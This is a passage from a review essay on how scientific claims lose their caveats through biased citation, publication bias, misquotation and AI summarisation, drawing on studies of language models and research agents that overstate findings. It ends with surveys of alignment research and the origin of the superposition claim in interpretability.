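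The same citation habits appeared in grant proposals. Greenberg requested 27 funded proposals from the US National Institutes of Health and received nine, of which eight contained biased citation or invented facts. One applicant justified a focus on β amyloid by citing two papers on the early build-up of the precursor. The first had proposed this build-up as a hypothesis, and the second had called it likely, citing the first. Nine proposals is a small sample, and the agency chose which ones to release, but they show that people used the distorted version of the evidence to decide what to study next.

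Part of the cause may be that authors take their wording from an intermediary, a paper that cites the original. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) used a language-processing model to compare about 13 million citing sentences with the closest matching sentence in the cited paper. When authors cited both the original and an intermediary, their sentences matched the original less well, and the match was even worse if the intermediary had described the original poorly. The score measures how much information two sentences share, so it can't isolate cases where a hypothesis came to be treated as fact. But the results suggest that errors pass from paper to paper well beyond research on one muscle disease.

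### When negative results go unpublished

Unlike the critical studies of β amyloid, many negative results are never published. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models how this affects a field's beliefs. In the model, researchers test one claim repeatedly, and readers revise their belief in it after each published result. When belief rises above an upper threshold, such as 99.9%, the field accepts the claim as fact and stops testing it. When belief falls below a lower threshold, the field rejects the claim. Nissen and colleagues note that reviews and textbooks begin to present claims accepted in this way without mentioning alternatives.

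Let α be the false positive rate, the chance that a test supports a false claim, and β the false negative rate, the chance that a test fails to support a true one. Readers hold their belief as log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability they assign to the claim being true. A published positive result adds ln((1 − β)/α) to the log odds, and a published negative result adds ln(β/(1 − α)), which is negative. Readers know α and β and calculate correctly, but they wrongly assume that researchers publish every result.

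With a 5% false positive rate and 80% power, a positive result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 0.80/0.05 = 16, and a negative result divides them by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. A reader who starts out 50% confident in the hypothesis will be 94% confident after one positive result, and still 77% confident after one positive and one negative. Updating this way is sensible if researchers publish everything, because only about one in 20 published tests of a false hypothesis would then be positive.

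Suppose researchers publish all their positive results but only a fraction ρ of their negative ones. For a false claim, the share of published tests that are positive is α/(α + (1 − α)ρ). The table shows how this share and the average change in belief depend on ρ.

| Negative results published | Positive share of published tests of a false claim | Average change in log odds per published test |
|---|---|---|
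| 5% | 51% | +0.66 |
| 9.4% | 36% | 0 |
| 20% | 21% | −0.66 |
| 100% | 5% | −1.34 |

When researchers publish 5% of negative results, about half the published tests of a false claim are positive, and belief in the claim rises. If positive and negative papers alternated, starting with a positive one, a reader who began 50% confident in the claim would pass 99.9% confidence with the ninth paper. When researchers publish 20% of negative results, belief falls and the field will usually reject the claim. The threshold between rising and falling belief is a publication rate of a little over 9% for negative results.

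Some real publication rates are close to this. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers had published 37 of 38 positive trials as positive, but only three of 24 negative trials (12.5%) as negative. That rate would be just enough to lower belief in the example above. But researchers had also published five other negative trials as if they were positive. If tests of a false claim were published in the same way, about two-thirds of the published results would be positive, and belief would rise quickly.

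Demanding more evidence doesn't necessarily help. If the average published paper pushes readers towards a false claim, a stricter threshold just makes them read more such papers before accepting it. In the model, stricter thresholds made readers more likely to accept false claims when the false positive rate was 25% and fewer than about 30% of negative results were published. True claims were rarely rejected, since a bias towards positive results works in their favour.

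In the model, false claims became accepted much less often when journals grew more willing to publish negative results as a claim gained acceptance, since a result that contradicts a popular belief is surprising. This may have happened in evolutionary ecology, where the first papers on a link between bodily symmetry and mating success were all positive and negative ones followed later. Publishing the critical studies of β amyloid did not help, because hardly anyone cited them, and a reader who finds papers by following references is unlikely to find them. Each critical study received about 4% as many citations as each supportive one, which would be well below the tipping point if citation worked just like publication. That comparison is loose, though, since the model's readers see a new test each time, while readers of the β amyloid literature kept seeing the same four studies.

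Nissen and colleagues base their conclusions on a model rather than measurements, and they acknowledge what it leaves out. It omits the fact that researchers often lose interest in a doubtful claim before anyone settles it. It also omits the fact that accepted claims have to fit with one another, so a false one can be discovered when it conflicts with the rest. Nissen and colleagues intend the model for modest claims that rest on one or two dozen studies. They reject extending it to questions such as whether smoking causes cancer, where the evidence is vast and well-funded opponents have looked hard for flaws.

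### Other claims that outgrew their evidence

The best-known case is a five-sentence letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found only four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of addiction, and concluded that it was rare in such patients. The letter gave no details of doses or methods.

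*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) found 608 citations of the letter, compared with a median of 11 for other letters from the same weeks. Of the citing articles, 439 (72%) used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (81%) didn't mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. Citations rose sharply after 1995, when the painkiller OxyContin came on the market and doctors were increasingly prescribing opioids for chronic pain, which the letter had not covered. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* quotes a 1998 article that used the letter as evidence that such patients were "literally at no risk for addiction".

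Unlike in Greenberg's case, the authors cited the letter directly, so they had no long chain of intermediaries to blame. They may still have copied the reference from each other, since until 2010 they would have needed a printed copy to check the letter. An author who wrote that addiction was "rare" was repeating Porter and Jick's own broad conclusion. The main fault was omitting that the patients were in hospital.

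Leung and colleagues believe that these citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by reassuring doctors, but this is hard to establish from citations. In *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, Becker and Fiellin (2017) think it unlikely that the letter by itself had a profound effect on medical care. They see it as one example of how drug companies and others influenced doctors. OxyContin's manufacturer, for example, pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors and others about the risk of addiction.

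The related idea of "pseudoaddiction" had even less evidence behind it. The term dates from 1989 and describes patients who seem addicted to opioids but really need better pain relief. *Pseudoaddiction* (Greene and Chambers, 2015) found 224 articles that discussed the idea. Only 18 of them contributed to it or questioned it, using anecdotes or theory, and none tested it.

A published refutation may not stop a claim like this. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, examined what happened to three critiques of the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behaviour when they know someone is studying them. The effect is named after experiments at an American factory in the 1920s and 1930s, where workers supposedly became more productive whether the lighting went up or down. The critics argued that the original data showed little or no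 such effect, or that the term was too vague to be useful.

Letrud and Hernes read 613 articles that cited one of the critiques. Of these, 468 affirmed the Hawthorne effect, 105 were neutral and 40 rejected it. Of the 468, 404 cited the critique as if it supported the effect. Most did so in passing, while describing steps taken to avoid the effect in their own studies. Letrud and Hernes think many of the citing authors had not read or understood the critique.

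The critiques may have worked better than these figures suggest. A researcher persuaded by one will probably stop mentioning the Hawthorne effect, and so will never appear among the 613. Letrud and Hernes acknowledge this and allow that such readers may be the majority. Their suggestion that the critiques may have helped spread the myth is therefore speculative. But someone who learns about the effect from the published literature reads only the researchers who still mention it.

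*Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) applied Greenberg's method on a much larger scale. It traced two familiar figures through 3,693 documents: that irrigated farming produces 40% of the world's crops, and that it takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for the figures provided original data. The paper reports that 80% of citation paths for the crop figure, and 60% for the water figure, ended in documents that gave neither data nor a source, or didn't contain the number. Its formula counts documents with at least one such path, and may count some twice, so the true shares could be lower.

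In this literature, citation weakened the claim almost as often as it strengthened it. Authors turned an uncertain figure into a definite one in 9% of the paths, for example by changing "approximately 70%" to "70%", and did the reverse in about 8%. When Puy and colleagues recalculated the water figure from the available data, 95% of their estimates fell between 70% and 85%, so the number that had been repeated without evidence was low but plausible. Tracing citations can show that a claim lacks support, but someone still has to check the data to find out if it is wrong.

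### Greenberg's choice of case

Greenberg was not a disinterested observer, since he chose the example himself and worked on the disease, inclusion body myositis. *Pharmacokinetics, Pharmacodynamics (PK/PD), and Safety Profile of Ulviprubart* (Needham, Henderson and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored, reports on a drug aimed at the immune cells that invade the muscle. The drug is based on a rival account of the disease, in which β amyloid is not the main cause. Fierce Biotech's *Abcuro's KLRG1 antibody flunks phase 2/3 muscle disease study* reports that the drug later missed its main goals in a trial of 272 patients. That is a setback for the rival account, but it doesn't support the β amyloid account or change which papers cited which before 2007.

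Greenberg's central figures depend little on his view of the disease. He published the wording of every statement and a list of every citation, so a sceptic can recount them. He had to use more judgement in deciding which studies counted against the claim, and Amato, who checked the extracted text, came from the same medical school. Greenberg found no one who had argued in print that the critical studies used poorer methods, though someone should have if that was a good reason to pass over them.

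Researchers have found the same pattern elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* traced the citations behind 51 studies of surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Authors who favoured the surgery cited each other heavily, while an article questioning whether it worked received two citations. As the previous section described, Leng found selective citation in reviews of diet and heart disease.

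Greenberg's case may not be typical. The studies supporting the claim he traced received, per paper, more than 20 times as many citations as the critical ones. Urlings and colleagues found a ratio of only about 1.5 in research on bisphenol A, and they report a similar average across other fields. Extreme cases attract investigators, and most people who traced these claims probably doubted them before they started. To learn how often a field accepts a claim in this way, someone would have to draw claims at random from its reviews and trace each one back to the data.

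## How qualifications are lost when findings are restated

Greenberg traced how a hypothesis came to be stated as fact over a series of papers. A writer can also make a finding sound broader than it is in a single sentence, by leaving out its qualifications.

### Four ways to widen a finding

In a trial of the drug dulaglutide, young people with type 2 diabetes who took 0.75 or 1.5 mg a week had better blood sugar control over 26 weeks than those who took a placebo. A careful summary might be: "Weekly dulaglutide may improve blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes, at least over 26 weeks." Each restatement below mainly changes one part of this summary.

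| What changes | Restatement |
|---|---|
| Certainty | Weekly dulaglutide improves blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes over 26 weeks. |
| Population | Weekly dulaglutide may improve blood sugar control in people with type 2 diabetes over 26 weeks. |
| Conditions of the test | Dulaglutide may improve blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes. |
| Description becomes advice | Doctors should consider 26 weeks of weekly dulaglutide for young people with type 2 diabetes. |

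Restating a finding as advice changes it the most. A finding that a drug works doesn't cover its side effects, its cost or the alternatives, and whether doctors should prescribe it depends on these too.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) used Meta's model Llama 3.3 to summarise the abstract of a trial of dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for that population. It omitted the dose, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo, which made the claim much broader than the original finding. It also added a claim about safety that the abstract's conclusion did not contain.

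A summary can widen a finding and still sound cautious. Another abstract in the same study described a comparison of two drugs for preventing blood clots after hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis, and reported clots within 90 days. Llama's summary added a hedge (a word that signals doubt), stating that the research "suggests" one drug is more effective after these operations, but it left out the osteoarthritis and the 90 days. Someone who only counted hedges would rate the summary as more careful than the original.

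Broader wording is sometimes justified. If several other trials agree with the first, "dulaglutide improves blood sugar control" may be the best short statement of what doctors know. But a reader who sees only the summary can't tell whether the writer knew of other trials or just left out the qualifications.

### How often authors misstate their sources

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies in which researchers checked about 32,000 quotations against their sources. A quotation here is any claim an author attributes to a source, whether or not it uses the source's words. An estimated 16.9% of quotations were wrong (pooled estimate, 95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). About half of the errors were major, meaning the source did not support the claim at all. In one case, authors wrote that immediate memory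 is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. Minor errors include a reference to "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

Ten years earlier, the same two researchers had put the error rate at 25.4% in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015). The rate fell because they changed how they counted. Some of the studies had counted references rather than quotations, and authors often quote a reference more than once, so in 2025 Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations in those studies. When they did the same for the older studies, the earlier figure dropped to 17.0%. They found no change in accuracy over about 40 years. The rate varies widely between studies, and they calculate that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%.

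Most of these errors matter to the papers that contain them. In an earlier study of psychiatric articles, Baethge judged 21% of the wrong quotations highly important to the citing paper's message and 5% negligible.

Baethge and Jergas warn that sorting quotations into right and wrong can miss subtle changes in meaning, so an error rate of about one in six doesn't measure how often authors drop a qualification. A checker may well have passed a sentence that turned "may" into "does". Chen and colleagues cite a study that came closer to measuring this, which examined 3,347 claims in leading psychology journals and found that about 19% either omitted crucial nuances or misrepresented the cited work entirely.

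Nobody has shown that reviews do worse than other papers. Most of the 46 studies examined original research articles, and Baethge and Jergas say that too few covered reviews for a comparison. Reviews could plausibly do better or worse. Chen and colleagues found that citing sentences matched their sources better when the cited paper was recent, freely available and from the author's own field. Review authors often have to cover old papers and neighbouring fields, which should make their citations less accurate. But their main task is to summarise studies, so they have more reason to read them closely than someone citing a paper in passing.

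### Measuring a change in certainty

Counting hedges is the simplest way to measure how certain a text sounds, but it works only moderately well. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021), trained readers rated about 1,500 findings by how certain they sounded. The correlation between the ratings and the number of hedges had a magnitude of only 0.55. One of the paper's examples, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", contains no hedge but is plainly uncertain.

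Pei and Jurgens then trained a language model on the ratings and used it to compare 6,586 findings in abstracts with news reports of the same findings. The news reports sounded less certain, which is surprising because other researchers had found that journalists exaggerate. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that about 30% of findings are stated with more certainty when the media report them.

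The news result should be treated with some caution for two reasons. Belem and colleagues tested models of the type Pei and Jurgens used and found that they gave nearly everything a high score, so they could barely tell moderate certainty from high certainty. Also, an abstract is already a summary. *All That Glitters Isn't Gold*, a survey of 300 biomedical papers from 2007, found that 73% of the papers acknowledged limitations but only 5% mentioned one in the abstract. A journalist who sounds less certain than the abstract may therefore be closer to the level of certainty in the full paper.

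People and programs that read only abstracts may also miss qualifications. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) describes a test in which a language model rated how strongly papers stated their main result. In some fields, the model usually rated the statement in the abstract as stronger than the one in the discussion section. The test covered one model and a few journals from one publisher.

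Authors also hedge less than they used to. *"We find that…" changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing* reports that hedges per 10,000 words fell by 36% to 40% from 1960 to 2020 in each of four fields: education, history, mechanical engineering and physics. *SciZoom* (2026) reports a further drop of 22.8% in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use. Models may have removed hedges while helping authors write, but the decline started decades before these models existed.

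Other authors can add to this when they restate a finding. *Data-driven classification of the certainty of scholarly assertions* describes a program trained to sort statements by certainty and applied to three chains of citations, one of them from Greenberg's study. Certainty tended to rise along the chains, though one author had stated the idea as near-certain four years before others did. The three chains were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how common such increases are.

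### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee ran the best-known test of how models summarise research. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, the newest from early 2025. Most summarised one of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 summarised full medical articles.

They looked for three kinds of generalisation in each text's conclusions. The first is a generic, which makes a claim about a whole category without saying how many of its members it applies to, as in "parental warmth is protective". The second is a result stated in the present tense, which extends the claim beyond the people studied. The third is a recommendation to act. They classed a text as generalised if it contained at least one of these, and they did not measure certainty.

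Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20% were generalised. The table shows the figures for the models' summaries under three prompts: a simple request for a summary, an instruction to work step by step, and an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested | not tested |
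| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they generalised, and they recommend Claude for summarising research. The evidence is good for Claude 2, an older model, which generalised in 19% of its summaries, about the same rate as the originals. The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It generalised twice as often as the abstracts, and almost exactly as often as ChatGPT-4.5, which they list among the models that overgeneralise. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. Neither meets the stricter threshold of 0.025 that Peters and Chin-Yee set for this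 analysis. Claude overgeneralised less than most of the other models, but the test can't rule out that its newer versions overgeneralised.

Across the models, asking for accuracy raised the odds of a generalised summary to 1.9 times those with the simple prompt, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet generalised less. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may backfire, much as telling people not to think of something can make them think of it, but they didn't test this.

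Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of each word. At temperature 0, where the model nearly always picks the most likely word, the odds of a generalised summary were 76% lower than at 0.7.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with short expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication on medical research that had covered all 100 of the full articles. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles, but those by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were. The odds that a summary was generalised were 4.85 times as high for these models as for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 40% of the experts' summaries were generalised, that odds ratio would mean about 76% of the models' summaries were, which is not quite twice the experts' rate. The experts were specialists writing for other doctors,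 so they set a higher standard than a typical press office would. The comparison included no Claude models.

The study's main limit is that Peters and Chin-Yee counted broader wording whether or not the evidence justified it. They say so, and treat the original text as the standard because the user had asked for a summary of it. But changing "was associated" to "is associated" might not change what anyone believes, and 54% of the 200 original abstracts were themselves generalised. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, overstates the study's results by saying that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases.

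How much a generic statement misleads also depends on who reads it. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that laypeople, scientists and two leading models interpreted such statements differently. The models may read them more broadly than the authors intended, which could be one reason the models' summaries are too broad.

### Certainty in newer models

No one appears to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's test on newer models, which would now be at least a generation ahead. In a related study, Belem and colleagues tested whether models preserve certainty when they rewrite a text. Most of the models they tested date from late 2025 and 2026, but two, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, are older. The models paraphrased 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and, separately, rewrote them as news. They also paraphrased and simplified 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4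 mini, then judged which version of each sentence sounded more certain. It compared each pair in both orders, without labels showing which sentence was the original. On a sample of 240 pairs, its judgments matched the average view of human readers better than a typical reader's did.

Even when paraphrasing a scientific finding, the models changed its certainty in 38% to 64% of cases, and they did so in 44% to 75% of the news versions. Human journalists' versions of the same findings changed the certainty in only 24% of cases, though the journalists had more context and weren't following the same instructions. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it.

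Larger models did not reliably do better. In the news task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 56% of cases, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 was no better overall than its smallest version. GPT-5.4 changed certainty in 46% of cases and erred in the other direction, lowering certainty about twice as often as it raised it.

A model that overgeneralises findings does not necessarily overstate their certainty. Llama 3.3, which generalised most in Peters and Chin-Yee's 2025 study, raised and lowered the certainty of scientific findings about equally often, and in radiology reports it lowered certainty more than it raised it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the most lopsided results on 500 whole abstracts, making 21% of claims more certain and only about 2% less certain. A user who chose Claude because of the 2025 study could therefore avoid overgeneralised findings but get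 overstated certainty. Belem and colleagues have not yet checked their method for whole abstracts against human judgments, so those figures are less reliable than the ones for single sentences.

These results also contradict the advice to set the temperature to 0. Setting it to 0 increased changes in certainty by 9% to 20%, mostly by making claims stronger. By contrast, *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that controlling temperature and using restrictive prompts reduced distortion when models translated a text back and forth. These studies measured different things in different models, and there is no good basis yet for recommending one temperature for all of them.

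The newer results on prompts are more encouraging. Belem and colleagues gave the models three instructions, adding one at a time: keep the meaning, add no unsupported content, and preserve the original's certainty. With all three, the share of news versions with altered certainty fell from 64% to 42%. The instruction about unsupported content is the closest to Peters and Chin-Yee's accuracy prompt, and it didn't backfire. Only the instruction about certainty stopped the models from raising certainty more often than they lowered it. But about 40% of the rewritten sentences still differed from the originals in certainty, so the errors had mostly become more balanced between the two directions.

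It is unclear why models tend to strengthen claims. One possible explanation is that people who rate answers during training prefer confident ones. Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen the claims they already agree with, and found no meaningful relationship between agreement and strengthening.

Reader preferences and counts of made-up facts are weak evidence of whether a summary keeps a finding's qualifications. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that some researchers think models have largely solved summarisation, citing findings that people and automated judges prefer models' summaries to human ones and that models' summaries contain fewer made-up facts. But a person choosing between two summaries may favour the smoother one, and "dulaglutide is effective" reads more smoothly than a sentence that includes the dose, the age group and the 26 weeks.

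### Tools that write cited reports

Many people now ask a model to search the web and write a report with citations. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested whether such reports draw stronger conclusions than their sources do. The paper calls this smoothing, because the report flattens out disagreements and exceptions in the evidence.

Singha Roy and colleagues' method first picks out a report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, one model searches all the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another looks for anything that limits or contradicts it. A third model compares the conclusion with the evidence and scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). They treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. The table gives the results for one of their four sets of questions.

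| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The order was similar on the other three sets. Even the GPT-5.6 models, which did best, overstated 23% to 32% of their conclusions on each set.

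The systems made some familiar errors, such as dropping the conditions of an experiment or using phrases like "definitively proves". Combining sources also creates an error that can't occur when a model summarises a single paper. One report concluded that three techniques for making models cheaper to run would together keep a very large model fast. There was evidence for each technique in particular settings, but none of the sources had tested all three together. The systems also tended to overstate their answers when asked which of two approaches was more promising, perhaps because they left out qualifications to justify picking one.

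Qualifications are lost partly because the systems open few of the documents they cite. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of them, and GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19%. For the rest, Luna relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, and snippets that short will rarely include a finding's limitations.

Singha Roy and colleagues then gave these two models the full text of the documents they had cited, instructions to match the strength of their claims to the evidence, or both. With both, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either one alone reduced overstatement much less. The main point of a conclusion often stayed the same. One report on how a system can keep old knowledge while learning new tasks had advised against ever permanently freezing the important parts of the model, although its sources contained evidence that freezing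 works. The revised version listed freezing as one of several options.

The percentages depend on the model that did the scoring. A person who scored 73 of the conclusions agreed that a conclusion was materially overstated in only 62% of the cases the model had flagged. Two human scorers also disagreed fairly often, so the scoring is partly subjective. Singha Roy and colleagues report no scores for reviews written by people, so their study can't show whether the tools are worse than human reviewers.

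Such tools looked better in earlier tests, which were easier because they checked only whether the cited page supported the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which the page did so between 78% and 94% of the time, depending on the tool. A claim can pass this kind of test even if other pages in the same report limit it.

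The problem hasn't gone away, but it is hard to say whether it has shrunk since early 2025 because each team measured something different. Current systems also differ so much that a single figure for "AI summaries" isn't very useful.

### Summaries of summaries

When a model summarises a review, the review may already have dropped qualifications from the primary studies. No one appears to have measured how the model's summary then changes the claims, at least not with a real review whose claims had been checked against those studies. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which models pass a text along a chain.

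In *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026), copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash relayed a text 100 times, each passing on the "important parts" to the next. One text was an invented news article about library renovations, in which the researchers tracked 26 details. On average, about nine survived. The name of the city always survived, while hedges were among the first details to disappear, typically after one step. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that losing hedges turns tentative claims into firm ones. But the claims they tracked disappeared just as quickly as the hedges, so in many cases the model may have dropped the whole statement.

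Their second experiment suggests the opposite. They wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight, from very tentative to absurdly certain, and scored each version's certainty from 0 to 10. The scores started between 2.4 and 7.2, but after 100 steps the model had made the tentative versions firmer and the overconfident ones more cautious, and all ended close to 4.4. Belem and colleagues did not find this convergence when models repeatedly paraphrased radiology reports. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round.

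So a model given an overconfident review might well make it sound more cautious, but that would only partly fix the problem. If a model gives everything the same moderate tone, a finding from dozens of good trials will sound about as doubtful as one from a single small trial. The model also can't restore facts that the review left out. It can change "dulaglutide is effective" to "dulaglutide may be effective", but it can't learn from the review that the trial lasted 26 weeks or that the patients were young. To find that out, it would have to open the original paper, which the research tools in Singha Roy and colleagues' study rarely did.

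## How surveys of alignment research present its claims

Newcomers to AI alignment, and the funders and officials who support the field, mostly learn what researchers have found from a handful of surveys. These surveys use very different methods to choose their material, and the literature they draw on is very different from the medical literature.

### The main surveys

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the most official standing. Governments at the 2023 AI safety summit in Bletchley, England, asked for the series. According to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a news item from the policy research institute IISD, the UK government commissioned the report and its secretariat sits within the UK's AI Security Institute. The report cites 1,451 works in 220 pages and covers the capabilities and risks of AI in general, so alignment research is only part of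 its subject. Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the text, which protected it from diplomatic editing but also left the choice of studies to their judgement, as in a narrative review. Unlike a Delphi panel, they attached no votes to their claims, so a reader can't tell how many of the 100-odd contributors would defend a given sentence.

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a conference in April 2025, where more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed what safety researchers should work on. It sorts the work into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them after release. The consensus in its title is about what deserves study. Two people who both want more research on deception may disagree about how often models deceive, so the document is poor evidence of what researchers believe about a disputed result.

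The yearly Shallow Review of technical AI safety is better for finding out who is working on what. The 2025 edition drew on a year of alignment preprints, Twitter, and posts on the Alignment Forum, the field's main discussion site. Its authors collected over 2,000 links and kept about 700. They say they were not specialists in most of the areas, spent about two hours on each entry, and mostly captured work that people can write a paper on. The review groups entries by research agenda and points to standing critiques, so a reader can at least see that an agenda has critics. More than 30 researchers gave feedback, but a reader still found three entries with invented titles. Coefficient Giving, one of the field's main funders, paid for the work.

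Two older academic surveys are now mostly of historical interest because they predate today's models. *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (Ji et al., 2023) organised the field around the goals of robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) listed 18 challenges and more than 200 open questions. Researchers who set out to list open questions have less reason to overstate what is known, and this format seems to have helped Anwar and colleagues keep their caveats.

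### What the surveys have to work with

Much of the evidence in alignment research is never published in a journal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. Its overview chart prints citations to formally published work in orange and citations to work without peer review in green, a simple method other surveys could copy. Bereska and Gavves (2024) remarked in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that the most accessible introductions to the subject were scattered across blogs and lists. The reference list of another survey, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), includes forum posts alongside conference papers. A survey that excluded all work without peer review would be tidier but would miss much of what researchers in the field argue about.

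A few companies also produce many of the key results, often about models that only they can examine. In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regretted that outsiders have no idea whether recent interpretability techniques apply to laboratories' models with unpublished designs. Developers replace their models within months, so a survey's evidence quickly becomes outdated.

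Survey authors can rarely pool results from alignment research, because studies of the same question often use different models and tools and define what they count differently. They therefore have to summarise the evidence in words, and their wording matters more than it would if they could also report a pooled estimate.

### The claim that neurons mix unrelated concepts

A neuron in an AI model is a unit that produces a number, called its activation, in response to the input. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which makes interpretability much harder than it would be if each neuron stood for one thing.

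*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made the idea well known. The researchers, working at OpenAI, had spent thousands of hours studying neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. One neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they wrote that it was not detecting anything common to cats and cars. They also described a circuit (a set of connected neurons) in which one layer had a car neuron and the next spread its signal over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They called this superposition, and suggested that networks do it to save neurons for more important tasks.

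The essay was otherwise optimistic about neurons and expressed the belief that the typical neuron was understandable. It labelled its three main claims speculative and said the work had only begun to understand a single vision model. It also complained that other people's nuanced papers about neural networks had led to much stronger beliefs than the papers supported.

Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that superposition can happen in a very small network. The network compresses a list of features, x, into a shorter list, h = Wx, then rebuilds the original as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the error, Σ aᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where aᵢ is the importance of feature i. With five features and two neurons, the network stores only the two most important features if all five are usually present. If each feature is usually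 absent, the network can store all five as overlapping combinations of the two neurons, because they seldom interfere with one another. Larger networks have much more room for this because, although only n directions can be perpendicular to each other in n dimensions, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

*Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrates superposition in toy networks, which leaves open how much of it occurs in real ones. The paper presents superposition as likely to carry over, but expresses much less confidence in other results, such as the geometry of the stored features. It also notes that real networks have both clean and polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer.

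The idea shaped the tools that followed. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes how to train a second network to rewrite a model's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Surveys soon covered both the problem and the tool, including *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026). Two research papers from mid-2026 also restate the claim as background: *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* and *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*.

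| Work | What it says about neurons | What it says about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues, 2020 | Networks "often contain" polysemantic neurons, but the typical neuron is understandable | They "seem to result from" superposition |
| *Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022 | Some are clean and some polysemantic, often in one layer | Superposition is "likely to generalize" from toy networks |
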